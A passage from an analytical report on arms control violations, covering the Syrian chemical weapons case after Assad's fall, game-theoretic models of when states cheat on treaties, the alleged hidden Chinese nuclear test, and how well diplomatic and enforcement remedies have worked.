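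The hospital records are a weakness in the Mechanism's case, though the case did not depend on them. The Mechanism acknowledged that it had not established whether they reflected staging or the confusion of an emergency. Doubts about who had handled the samples matter less because the Syrian government supplied its own samples from the crater, and these also contained sarin. Rebels staging the attack would also have needed sarin made with an ingredient matching the government's. They could conceivably have stolen it, but nobody has documented such a theft, and they would still have had to stage the explosion.

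In April 2020 the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team reported on three attacks on Ltamenah, a town near Khan Shaykhun, in the last week of March 2017, before the Khan Shaykhun attack. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on 24 and 30 March and chlorine on the town's hospital on 25 March. Sarin attacks more than two years after the last declared chemicals had left Syria meant that either the declaration was false or the government had started production again.

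### Vetoes, air strikes and the suspension

The Security Council had promised in Resolution 2118 to act against violations. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on the Mechanism's first findings. In April Russia vetoed a resolution condemning the attack on Khan Shaykhun, and in October and November it vetoed three attempts to extend the Mechanism's mandate, so the Mechanism closed. In April 2018 Russia vetoed a United States proposal for a replacement.

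Other governments then turned to the OPCW, where Russia could vote against a proposal but not veto it. In June 2018 a special conference of the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers, and the OPCW set up the Investigation and Identification Team. Russia objected that this gave a technical organisation a political role that belonged to the Security Council. This is a serious legal argument about the OPCW's powers, but it would have carried more weight if Russia had not just blocked the same work in the Security Council.

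The United States also used force, firing 59 cruise missiles at the Shayrat air base three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. A year later, on 7 April 2018, an attack on Douma, near Damascus, killed dozens of people. American, British and French forces struck three sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached Douma. One was a research centre at Barzah, which inspectors had visited twice in 2017 without seeing any forbidden work.

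The Douma investigation caused the most bitter dispute. The Fact-Finding Mission reported in 2019 that attackers had probably used chlorine. Leaked documents showed that an OPCW engineer thought somebody might have placed the two gas cylinders by hand, and Russia cited the documents as evidence of a cover-up. In 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team examined and rejected this theory. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people.

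The OPCW has not confirmed a sarin attack after Khan Shaykhun. That may be partly because of the 2017 strike, but the Syrian government was also winning the war by then and had fewer towns left to retake. The government kept using chlorine after the strike.

After the Ltamenah report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days from 9 July 2020 to declare the facilities behind the attacks and all its remaining chemical weapons, and to settle the open questions about its declaration. Syria did none of these. In April 2021 the conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office in the OPCW. It was the first time the organisation had punished a member in this way, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

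The penalty was mild. Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and that all its duties under the convention continued. With Russian and Iranian help, Assad had by then survived a decade of war, and losing a vote in The Hague gave him little reason to expose his own officers. When his government fell, Syria had still not met any of the three demands.

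### What came out after Assad fell

Rebels led by Ahmed al-Sharaa took Damascus in December 2024, and Assad fled to Russia. Israel immediately bombed sites it linked to chemical and other strategic weapons. Its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, said the aim was to keep the weapons from extremists. The fear was reasonable because Syria's army had just collapsed, but the bombs may also have destroyed evidence that inspectors needed to reconstruct the programme's history.

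Sharaa's government promised to cooperate, and in March 2025 OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites. Besides the 26 declared locations, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. It does not yet know how many were. Some may be empty stores or have no connection to chemical weapons.

The first results came from old buried barrels. Samples from August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent, and a second set from January 2026 contained another. That month the government handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents. By June it had given inspectors more than 60,000 pages and arranged 32 visits, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

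The search has also had setbacks. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Israeli military action delayed some of the OPCW's trips in 2025, as Britain complained in *This is a window of opportunity* (2025). In March 2026 the OPCW pulled its staff out of Syria for several weeks because of the regional war that followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran.

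In May 2026, a team visiting undeclared sites near the northern coast and in central Syria found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands more pages of records. On 15 June the government amended Syria's declaration to add another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and two sites where it was storing the finds.

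The empty weapons included M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets. An American diplomat told the Security Council that these resembled the weapons used at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and Ghouta in 2013, according to the UN transcript *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). The match shows that the old government had such weapons and hid them, which makes the claim that rebels carried out both attacks still harder to believe. It does not identify the unit that fired a particular rocket.

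In June, Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame. In September he welcomed Syria's cooperation but said the OPCW could have settled the matter years earlier and had delayed for political reasons. The June amendment is strong evidence against his claim, because it confirmed that the inspectors had been right to doubt Assad's declaration. OPCW inspectors took part in the May search and checked the stored weapons against the new declaration, so the evidence does not rest only on the word of the new government, which has a political interest in exposing its predecessor.

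On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. The 2021 decision had required Syria to meet all three earlier demands first, and 19 issues were still open. The conference had therefore created an exception in November 2025 that let the Council take account of progress, and had stated that the exception set no precedent. The exception rewarded a government that was cooperating and had not committed the violations, but it removed some of the leverage over Syria before the work was finished.

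In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions it had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014. Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that Syrian authorities have also detained 18 suspects, including senior military, political and technical officials, and are preparing a first court hearing.

Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new director-general, told the convention's members on 24 November that her staff had identified more suspected equipment early that month. She and Syrian ministers had agreed to speed up the work, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency.

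### What the 2013 deal removed and what it missed

The deal removed far more than air strikes could have. Bombing the stores would have risked spreading poison over nearby towns and would probably have left much of the stockpile intact. Under the deal, ships carried away the ingredients for hundreds of tonnes of nerve agent in less than a year. In the summer of 2014 the Islamic State was seizing much of eastern Syria, so there was a real danger that it would have captured some of the weapons if they had still been in the country.

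Syria's agreement to give up its chemical weapons did not cover chlorine. Syria could buy chlorine legally for civilian use and then drop it from helicopters in improvised bombs, so even an honest declaration would not have prevented those attacks. Only fear of the consequences could have prevented them, and the Security Council could not impose sanctions without Russia's consent.

The deal also left Syria with a hidden capacity to use sarin. Its size is still unknown because the 42 bombs destroyed in August were empty and the OPCW has not published a total for the undeclared chemicals. The hidden stockpile may have been small compared with the 1,300 tonnes that left the country, but a few filled bombs were enough to kill dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun.

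The short deadlines got most of the chemicals out while Assad still feared an attack and Russia still wanted the deal to succeed. But they also meant that inspectors spent the first months, when they had the most leverage, counting and moving what Syria had declared. By the time they had collected enough samples to challenge Syria about the rest, the declared stockpile was gone, and so was the immediate threat of American strikes. A slower schedule might have allowed a more thorough search, but it would have left the main stockpile in a war zone for longer.

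Syria's present government appears willing to comply but lacks protective equipment, trained staff and safe access to some sites. A November 2025 OPCW assessment listed what foreign donors could supply. Money and training may solve much of this, but they cannot replace records that Assad's officials or Israeli bombs destroyed. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told an interviewer in May 2026 that he did not believe Syria would ever have a completely accurate declaration, according to Flatoff.

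## Conditions under which states choose to cheat

Syria's government knew that inspectors would look for its chemical weapons, and it kept some anyway. Whether cheating makes sense to a government depends on what it can gain, how likely others are to find out, and what they will do about it. Political scientists have built models of this decision and compared some of them with the history of arms control. The models help explain the Soviet, Russian, Iraqi, North Korean and Syrian violations, though none fits every case.

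### The basic calculation

Suppose a government gains *G* by cheating and loses *L* if others punish it. They detect the violation with probability *p*, and once they have detected it they punish it with probability *q*, so the overall chance of punishment is *pq*. If complying is worth zero, cheating pays on average when:

(1 − *pq*)*G* > *pqL*, or *pq* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 30, a government expects to gain from cheating unless the chance of punishment is at least 10/40, or 25 percent. If punishment always follows detection, a 25 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If punishment follows detection only 30 percent of the time, the chance of detection has to be 83 percent. If punishment follows detection less than 25 percent of the time, no inspection system can deter this government, because it would expect to gain from cheating even if it were certain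 to be caught.

The formula leaves out delay. It assumes that punishment takes away whatever the cheater gained, but a state caught late may already have the weapon and keep it. Cheating is then worthwhile whenever *G* is greater than *pqL*, and the chance of punishment has to reach one third to deter it. Delay can also lower *q*, since other states have more reason to hesitate to punish a cheater once it has nuclear weapons.

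Mistaken accusations also weaken deterrence. Suppose a state that complies still faces a 10 percent risk of punishment. Its average loss from complying is then 3, so cheating becomes relatively more attractive and the threshold rises to 13/40.

| Assumption | Chance of punishment needed to deter | Detection needed if punishment is certain | Detection needed if *q* is 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic case | 25% | 25% | 83% |
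| Cheater keeps its gain when punished | 33% | 33% | Cannot deter |
| 10% risk of punishment for a state that complies | 32.5% | 32.5% | Cannot deter |

By the late 1990s, Saddam Hussein's advisers had come to believe that sanctions would continue whatever Iraq did, so the sanctions gave them no incentive to comply.

The decision depends on the government's own estimates of these numbers, which can be badly wrong. North Korea seems not to have known how much the IAEA could learn from its samples, and Soviet officials did not expect serious trouble over the Krasnoyarsk radar. The formula also treats the state as one person, although the officials who gain from a violation may not be the ones who suffer for it.

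The chance of detection depends partly on how often other states choose to look. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, modelled both sides' choices and found that better verification technology leads states to use it less often. For example, deterrence in the basic case above requires a 25 percent chance of detection. To reach that, inspectors must use a method half the time if it catches half of all violations when used, but only a quarter of the time if it catches all of them.

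In game-theoretic models of inspection, some cheating usually remains. If nobody cheated, governments would stop paying for inspections, and cheating would become worthwhile again. A low number of inspections can therefore mean that verification is working well, or that it is working badly, as in Assad's Syria, where no state requested a challenge inspection.

### Inspections that reveal too much

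If detection deters cheating, it is puzzling that states don't simply agree to more inspections. Coe and Vaynman explain this with a model in which one state may arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. The second state can offer a deal, or it can respond with force, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Leaving out the discount that states apply to future benefits, a deal can deter secret arming if:

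[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λB* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding conflict or an arms race, *B* is how much better off the cheater would be getting the weapon than being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward the cheater risks losing, and the right side is its expected gain.

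With invented values of 10 for *S*, 30 for *B* and 0.5 for *k*, the required chance of detection is about 17 percent when a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success, and about 44 percent when it has a 20 percent chance. States that could build a weapon quickly therefore need closer monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman assume that everybody learns of a new weapon as soon as it exists, because its owner will want to use it in bargaining. This is plausible for nuclear weapons but does not fit the Soviet biological weapons, which Moscow kept denying long after it had them.

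In the model, a strong temptation to cheat does not by itself rule out a deal, because the other state could in principle send enough inspectors to watch every relevant building and see any cheating at once. But inspectors also learn other things, such as where an army is weak or how a dictator protects himself. A deal needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather attack than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

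Coe and Vaynman add in an appendix that a state without a deal would keep inspectors out even if everybody already knew it was arming, because openness would weaken it in a war. Refusing inspections is therefore poor evidence of a violation, including when governments cite Russia's closed military laboratories.

The evidence comes from Iraq, the years between the world wars, and the Cold War. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could easily follow the work. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so France insisted on inspections, which Britain refused. The head of the British navy spoke privately of the "bareness of the cupboard". Inspectors would have found British stocks so low that France might have stopped believing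 Britain's promise to defend it.

The naval treaties also show that states relying on spies can miss small violations. The British Admiralty accepted that it might miss small excesses in tonnage and thought they would hardly matter. Japan's oversized cruisers were among the violations it missed.

The INF Treaty is the best evidence for the theory, because both sides' views of the risk changed during the negotiations. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union called this spying, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and other secrets. In later talks the United States asked for access to only one Soviet missile factory. A sensor there could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing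 the design of the others. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence.

Coe and Vaynman overstate their case when they say that, without this trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. Fear for Saddam's safety explains much of the obstruction after 1995, but until then Iraq was also hiding a biological weapons programme. The 1972 ban on biological weapons is a bigger problem for their theory. Foreign intelligence could not monitor Soviet laboratories and the treaty provided no inspectors, so their model predicts no deal. The United States signed anyway because it thought it was giving up little.

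They also point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but the fear of inspections did not necessarily cause all of that spending, since states had other reasons to arm.

### When civilian technology provides cover

The type of weapon affects both how much inspection a treaty needs and how much inspectors would learn by accident. Inspectors need less access if outsiders can easily tell military from civilian uses. If armed forces and industry use the same technology everywhere, any access reveals more about other things. Scholars sorted 24 modern weapons technologies by these two features and counted 29 cases, because five technologies changed category over time.

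Nuclear technology is hard to judge from outside, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But it is concentrated in a few specialized sites, so inspectors can visit them without learning much about the rest of a country's forces. This helps explain why states accepted IAEA inspections. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

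Warships and combat aircraft are fairly easy to recognise, but they are so common that inspecting them might reveal a great deal about a country's forces. Agreements on such weapons mostly rely on national intelligence or on inspections strictly limited in time and place. Sixteen of the 29 cases belong to this group.

Agreements have been rarest where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The five cases are cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Moscow wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. Military artificial intelligence probably belongs in this group, because the evidence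 of its purpose is inside the software and the same methods are spreading through the whole economy.

The ban on biological weapons is the only treaty in this group that states concluded, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. This fits the expectation that states are more likely to cheat when a treaty lacks the necessary inspections, though a single case is weak evidence.

This approach also offers a different explanation for the first strategic arms agreement. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, and SALT succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, but the rockets had also changed. In 1962 American analysts reported that Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the missiles were in hardened silos, and the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites, so analysts could tell them apart. Because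 both changes happened in the same years, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Sorting technologies into two levels on each scale takes judgement, and the result does not account for politics. It also leaves out some kinds of cover. Russia used lawful missiles, not a civilian product, as cover for the 9M729.

### What governments expect from one another

Many states will give up a weapon only if others do. In 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked governments on what terms they would renounce nuclear weapons, and most of the 62 that replied said their neighbours would have to do the same. *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (Kaplow) argues that each member of such a treaty needs a certain level of compliance from the rest. A state without serious enemies may stay in the treaty however many others cheat, while a threatened state with good engineers may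 want almost everybody to comply. As members learn of violations, or see years pass without any, they revise their expectations and sometimes their own behaviour.

He tested this on members of the NPT from 1968 to 2010, excluding the five states the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. He compared each state's likelihood of having a nuclear weapons programme with the change over three years in the number of members that had such a programme. Going from a slightly improving trend to a slightly worsening one raised the estimated probability by about 25 percentage points for states already at high risk of seeking a bomb, but made hardly any difference for most members.

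The effect appeared only when about a quarter or more of the members had accepted substantial IAEA inspections. Without inspectors, a clean record may just mean that nobody has checked for violations. Good verification therefore makes a clean record more reassuring, but it also makes news of cheating more damaging.

The link Kaplow found remained when he controlled for rivals with nuclear programmes and, in another test, when he counted only violations outside a state's own region. These results count against the simpler explanation that states arm when a neighbour does, whatever the condition of the treaty. The regional test also helps with a second problem, because his main measure seems to count a state's own programme in the trend, which would automatically produce some of the correlation.

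The statistics rest on only nine violators, states that had a nuclear weapons programme while they belonged to the treaty. Historians disagree about when some of these programmes began. Governments at the time also did not know everything that later researchers know. To account for this, Kaplow assumed that less informed states missed the first five years of other countries' programmes, and got similar results.

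The 1990s are a mixed example. Kaplow points out that no country started a nuclear weapons programme in that decade. South Africa had dismantled its weapons, and dozens of countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the decade began with the exposure of Iraq's programme and of North Korea's false declaration. No wave of cheating followed, perhaps because governments responded with stronger inspections and those two countries seemed exceptional.

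Kaplow (2022) also uses Japan as an example in *Compliance*, a chapter of a later book. Japanese officials studied a nuclear option after China's first test in 1964, and warned the Americans that further tests by India or others might push Japan towards a bomb. Japan ratified the NPT in 1976. Its officials paid attention to what other countries were doing, but they also relied on American protection, which would have been a good reason to stay non-nuclear even if the treaty had been doing badly.

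Governments may also change their minds about a rival when its politics change. In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman studies about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval often makes such agreements more likely. A state that is 90 percent sure its rival would cheat sees no point in a treaty. If a new leader or a domestic crisis lowers that estimate toward 50 percent, a deal may be worth trying, provided it includes intrusive inspections. Vaynman calls this "risking". States that used to trust each other may respond to new doubts by writing down an informal understanding and adding a little reporting, which she calls "hedging".

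Her opening example is again the INF Treaty. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out how the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the 1986 elections would affect American policy. The two governments signed the treaty that December.

Vaynman's theory addresses when states make agreements and how they design them, so it explains cheating only indirectly. A treaty made possible by one leader may outlast that leader's time in office. Russia began violating the INF Treaty in the 2000s, under a government that had no stake in Gorbachev's concessions.

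### The violations compared

The table compares the cases from the earlier sections. Only Iraq left recordings of what its leaders said in private at the time. For the other cases, the entries on what governments expected are mostly inferred from the governments' conduct or from what insiders said later.

| Violation | Motive | Belief about rivals | Cover | Expected detection | Expected punishment | Who decided |
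|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | New weapons; money for laboratories | Americans might be cheating too | Civilian medicine | Low: no inspectors | Low: Soviet veto | Party leaders, urged on by scientists and officers |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | A cheaper site | No known role | Space tracking | Building sure to be seen, purpose deniable | Low | Ustinov and the General Staff |
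| 9M729 missile | A useful banned weapon | Americans would stay bound | Tests of lawful missiles | Low: inspections had ended | Unclear | Not known |
| Iraq after 1991 | Means to rebuild; later, Saddam's safety | Iran was a threat; Americans would keep sanctions | Animal feed and pesticide plant | Low at first | High, but confession also seemed costly | Saddam, advised by Hussein Kamel |
| North Korea | Keeping a nuclear option | Americans might attack | A tiny declared amount of plutonium | Low: misjudged the sampling | Unclear | Top leadership; no records |
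| Syria | Keeping sarin for use in the war | Americans might strike if Syria gave up nothing | A real handover of most chemicals | Moderate: war limited access | Low once the threat of strikes faded | Assad's government; no records |

The violators differed widely in how much they stood to gain. Nuclear weapons might have protected North Korea's government from attack, while placing the radar at Krasnoyarsk mainly saved the Soviet Union money. A government may break a treaty for a small gain if it expects little reaction, so watching only for violations that could change the balance of power would be a mistake.

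Krasnoyarsk also shows why a high chance of detection may not deter cheating. Soviet leaders could hardly have hoped to hide a building of that size from satellites. They seem to have expected that their claim that it was for space tracking, or American indifference, would limit the consequences. In the formula, *p* was high and they underestimated *q* or *L*.

Governments had reason to expect weak punishment in several of the other cases. Kaplow observes in another paper that states often put pressure on violators, but most international security institutions have no formal way to punish them. The Soviet Union and Syria could also count on a veto in the Security Council. Iraq is the exception, because it was already under an embargo and feared that confessing would prolong it.

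The formula also barely accounts for disagreements inside a government. Soviet biologists wanted modern laboratories, the General Staff preferred an easier building site, and Kamel advised Saddam to declare as little as possible. These people benefited or avoided trouble by breaking the rules, while their country bore most of the consequences of being caught, so threats against the state as a whole may not deter them.

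### Joining in order to cheat

Some governments intend to break a treaty when they join it, while others decide to do so years later. If Leitenberg's date is right, the Soviet Union already intended to cheat when it signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972, because the party leadership had approved an expanded weapons programme a few months earlier. Syria submitted a false declaration within weeks of joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, although it joined mainly to avoid an American attack.

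A state that joins a treaty already intending to violate it is better off inside the treaty than outside. Membership can calm suspicion, encourage rivals to disarm, and bring trade or aid, and it constrains the state little if nobody checks compliance. Inspectors have their best chance of catching the state at the beginning, when it has to submit its first declaration and has not had years to make its records agree.

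The Soviet Union complied with the ABM Treaty for seven years before it decided to build the radar at Krasnoyarsk, and Russia inherited the INF Treaty from a government with different aims. Iraq had belonged to the NPT for a decade when Saddam ordered research on nuclear weapons. In each case, a new need or a new leader changed the state's judgment about whether to comply. Early compliance gave little assurance of later compliance, and inspections that ended on a fixed date, as they did under the INF Treaty, could not help detect violations after that date.

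A state that no longer wants to be bound by an arms control treaty can usually withdraw lawfully, but withdrawing would free its rivals to respond, while a secret violation keeps them bound. The choice to cheat therefore depends partly on how much the government values its rivals' continued restraint. This gives other parties some leverage, but only if they detect the violation while the cheater still needs that restraint.

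North Korea doesn't fit neatly into either group. It joined the NPT to get Soviet power reactors when it was already building the reactor that later made its plutonium. No available document shows whether it planned to cheat from the start or wanted to keep the option open.

### How common is cheating?

The rate of cheating on the NPT depends heavily on which states are counted. The nine violators are about 5 percent of the 187 members that the treaty had by 2010 in Kaplow's data. But most members never wanted a bomb, so their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty restrains anyone. Of the 16 states outside the five recognised nuclear powers that had a weapons programme after 1968, nine, or more than half, belonged to the treaty for at least part of that programme. This count leaves out any state that wanted a bomb but never started a programme because of the treaty.

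Kaplow does not count technical breaches such as missing paperwork, which were far more common. As late as 1995, only 55 percent of NPT members had the full safeguards agreement the treaty requires, though this rose to 87 percent by 2010. Most of the states without an agreement had little or no nuclear industry, so this is the kind of lapse Chayes and Chayes had in mind. Deliberate cheating makes up a small share of all breaches, but it is much more common among states that want the forbidden weapon.

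Any count also misses undiscovered violations. Kaplow had to add Libya and Syria to an older list of nuclear programmes. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, about three decades after starting it. Syria began building a secret reactor in 2001, which became widely known only after Israel bombed it in 2007.

False accusations inflate the count of cheats. If 5 of a treaty's 100 members cheat, and intelligence agencies catch 80 percent of cheats but wrongly suspect 5 percent of honest states, the agencies will accuse four cheats and about five honest states. More than half of the accusations will be false, even though the agencies judge about 94 of the 100 states correctly. Kaplow thinks that false alarms about nuclear programmes are rare and names Iraq before the 2003 invasion as the most prominent example. But governments can identify a false alarm only after someone has established the facts,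 which is often impossible.

### The charge of a secret Chinese nuclear test

In February 2026 two senior US State Department officials said China had carried out a nuclear test in June 2020 and hidden it by "decoupling", a way of muffling the shock that an underground explosion sends through the rock. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that the officials relied on a signal from a monitoring station set up under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. China and the United States have signed that treaty, but it has never taken effect.

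Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's monitoring organisation, confirmed that its network had picked up two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart on 22 June 2020. The network can identify likely nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far weaker. Floyd said the data alone could not establish their cause.

The faint signal does not rule out a hidden Chinese test. Decoupling is meant to make a larger explosion look like a small one, so such a test might produce this kind of signal, but so might a cause unrelated to nuclear weapons. The United States may have other intelligence that it has not published. *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, an analysis by Rombach and Wirth for a German research institute, also treats the charge against China as unconfirmed.

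On-site inspections might have settled the matter, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force. Opponents of ratification in the US Senate argued in 1999 that the ban would be too hard to verify, yet not ratifying has kept the United States from using the treaty's strongest means of verification. The accusation is also politically useful, because President Trump had threatened in October 2025 to resume American testing "on an equal basis". That is a reason to ask for more evidence, although it does not make the accusation false.

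The American government has since tried both talks and better detection. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report from September that the United States and China had been quietly discussing China's growing arsenal and the doubts over testing. On 30 September the US nuclear security agency set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that the experiment imitated the kind of muffled test that China is suspected of carrying out.

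The results may help analysts judge the next suspicious signal, and also the old one if the recordings from 2020 are clear enough to compare. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing in October for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Visits to the known Chinese test site at Lop Nur would probably not resolve the charge by themselves, because the two events took place more than 100 kilometres away.

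## How managerial and enforcement remedies performed in these cases

Detecting a violation does not end it. In January 1961 Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US government's arms control agency, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* about what should happen after detection. Most of the debate at the time was about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé pointed out that a government planning to cheat would also study how to discourage, get around or absorb the other side's reaction. Even very good inspections would not deter a government that thought it could do this.

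In a 1960 memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé considered four reactions to a detected violation. World opinion might turn against the violator. The injured country might respond politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the treaty, or take military measures that go further.

According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, Iklé expected little from world opinion because people soon forget. He thought that political and economic sanctions would affect cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and would rarely be enough without military measures. Merely restoring the balance would not deter much either. If a government gains 10 by cheating and expects a 90 percent chance of a response that only cancels this gain, it still comes out 1 ahead on average. Iklé therefore wanted the injured countries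 to show that they would make a "double sacrifice", by spending more on defence and accepting the risks of a faster arms race.

### Why governments often respond weakly

Iklé foresaw that an injured government might let a violation pass to protect other policies that seemed more promising. Britain and the United States did this in 1990, when they kept quiet about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Keith Payne, an American defence scholar, claims in a foreword to Dodge (2026), *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, that Washington typically avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The biological weapons case only partly supports this claim, because the two governments also wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification. The Krasnoyarsk radar is evidence against it, because Washington pressed Moscow about the radar for six years.

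Democratic leaders also have to win support at home for a costly response. In 2013 the British parliament voted against joining a strike on Syria, and the US Congress seemed likely to refuse as well. Roberts adds that during the Cold War the most extreme opponents and supporters of arms control dominated the American debate about violations. The opponents treated every allegation as proof that treaties were useless, while the supporters dismissed the allegations as attacks on the treaties. Under President Clinton, how to bring North Korea and Iraq back into compliance became a partisan issue. The injured country may also be unwilling to restore the military balance. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969 and was not going to make new ones just because Russia had kept some.

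When a treaty has many members, most of them may have little to fear from a particular violation. Roberts found that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and that East Asian governments took little interest in doing so with Iraq. Members who do not want to act can also dispute the evidence. In the early 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with a poison known as yellow rain. Many American allies were unconvinced and came to distrust US evidence. Antonia Chayes notes in *Security in an Age of Anxiety* (2006) that yellow rain turned out to be a natural phenomenon.

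The table shows what governments hoped to achieve with each remedy and where they tried it.

| Remedy | What it was meant to change | Main uses in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Private consultation | The violator's conduct, without humiliating it | Soviet laboratories, Krasnoyarsk, 9M729, North Korea |
| Help or payment | The violator's ability or willingness to comply | Former Soviet institutes, North Korea, Syria |
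| Clarifying declarations | Gaps and errors in the official account | Iraq, North Korea, Syria |
| Public exposure | The violator's reputation | Krasnoyarsk, 9M729, Syria |
| Suspension of rights | The violator's standing in an organisation | North Korea in 1994, Syria in 2021 |
| Sanctions | The cost of continuing to cheat | Iraq, North Korea after 2006, Russian missile makers |
| Threats and force | The violator's fear of attack, or its weapons | Iraq, Syria |

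### Consultation, help and corrected declarations

Private talks did not by themselves end any of these violations. They did settle smaller disputes, such as the one over the radar parts at Gomel, where Moscow lost little by giving way. The superpowers' poor use of consultation may help explain the failures. Antonia Chayes read the classified minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission and found that its meetings in the Reagan years consisted largely of finger-pointing, with little cooperation. The private protests over biological weapons were much more considerate, but they did not stop that programme either. That case is an imperfect test of persuasion, because Gorbachev may have been too weak to close the programme.

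Technical help worked best where a government was already willing to comply. Foreign money paid to convert many former Soviet biological weapons institutes, but only those that Moscow was willing to open, and some of these might have stopped weapons work anyway for lack of state funding. In Syria in 2014, foreign ships and destruction plants provided capacity that the government lacked, but could do nothing about the sarin that Assad had chosen to keep.

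Dorn and Fulton (1997), in *Securing Compliance with Disarmament Treaties*, distinguish between incentives and punishments as ways to disarm an unwilling state, and they use North Korea as an example of both. North Korea could have stopped its reactor without help, so the promised oil and power stations were a reward for doing so rather than assistance. The plutonium freeze that followed lasted eight years. However, according to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said that sanctions had been instrumental in North Korea's decisions. The Security Council had not imposed any by then, so his statement is evidence that the threat of sanctions mattered. Since the reward and the threat came together, nobody can say how much North Korea would have conceded for either alone.

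Requests to clarify declarations produced a lot of information but rarely a full confession. Inspectors showed that Iraq, North Korea and Syria had submitted false accounts. North Korea then refused further access, and Assad's government mostly corrected errors that inspectors had already found. Iraq disclosed much more in 1995, but only after Hussein Kamel, who knew its secrets, fled to Jordan.

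The inspections were still useful to the other parties. Antonia Chayes points out that before the 2003 invasion, UN inspectors judged Iraq's weapons more accurately than American intelligence did. She also suggests that the presence of inspectors until 1998 helped persuade Saddam to get rid of the weapons. Iraq did destroy most of its undeclared weapons within months of the inspectors' arrival, which fits her view, but it was also under an embargo and feared another attack, so the inspections were not the only cause.

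### Public exposure and suspension

Public exposure probably helped in the Krasnoyarsk case, where anyone with a satellite picture could check the accusation and Gorbachev wanted a good reputation in the West. It did not stop Putin's missile program or Assad's chemical attacks. In 2016 UN and OPCW investigators publicly held Syrian forces responsible for chlorine attacks, and the Syrian air force dropped sarin the following spring. Both leaders could rely on a friendly or controlled press at home and by then had little goodwill in the West to lose.

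Improving relations are another possible explanation for the outcome at Krasnoyarsk. Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, argued in a 2020 survey on New Paradigms Forum that Moscow's violations have closely followed the global security environment. The Soviet Union gave up the radar as the Cold War was ending, which fits his argument, but it continued its biological weapons programme through the same years. Better relations may have made it easier for Moscow to admit a visible violation while doing little to end one that was still hidden.

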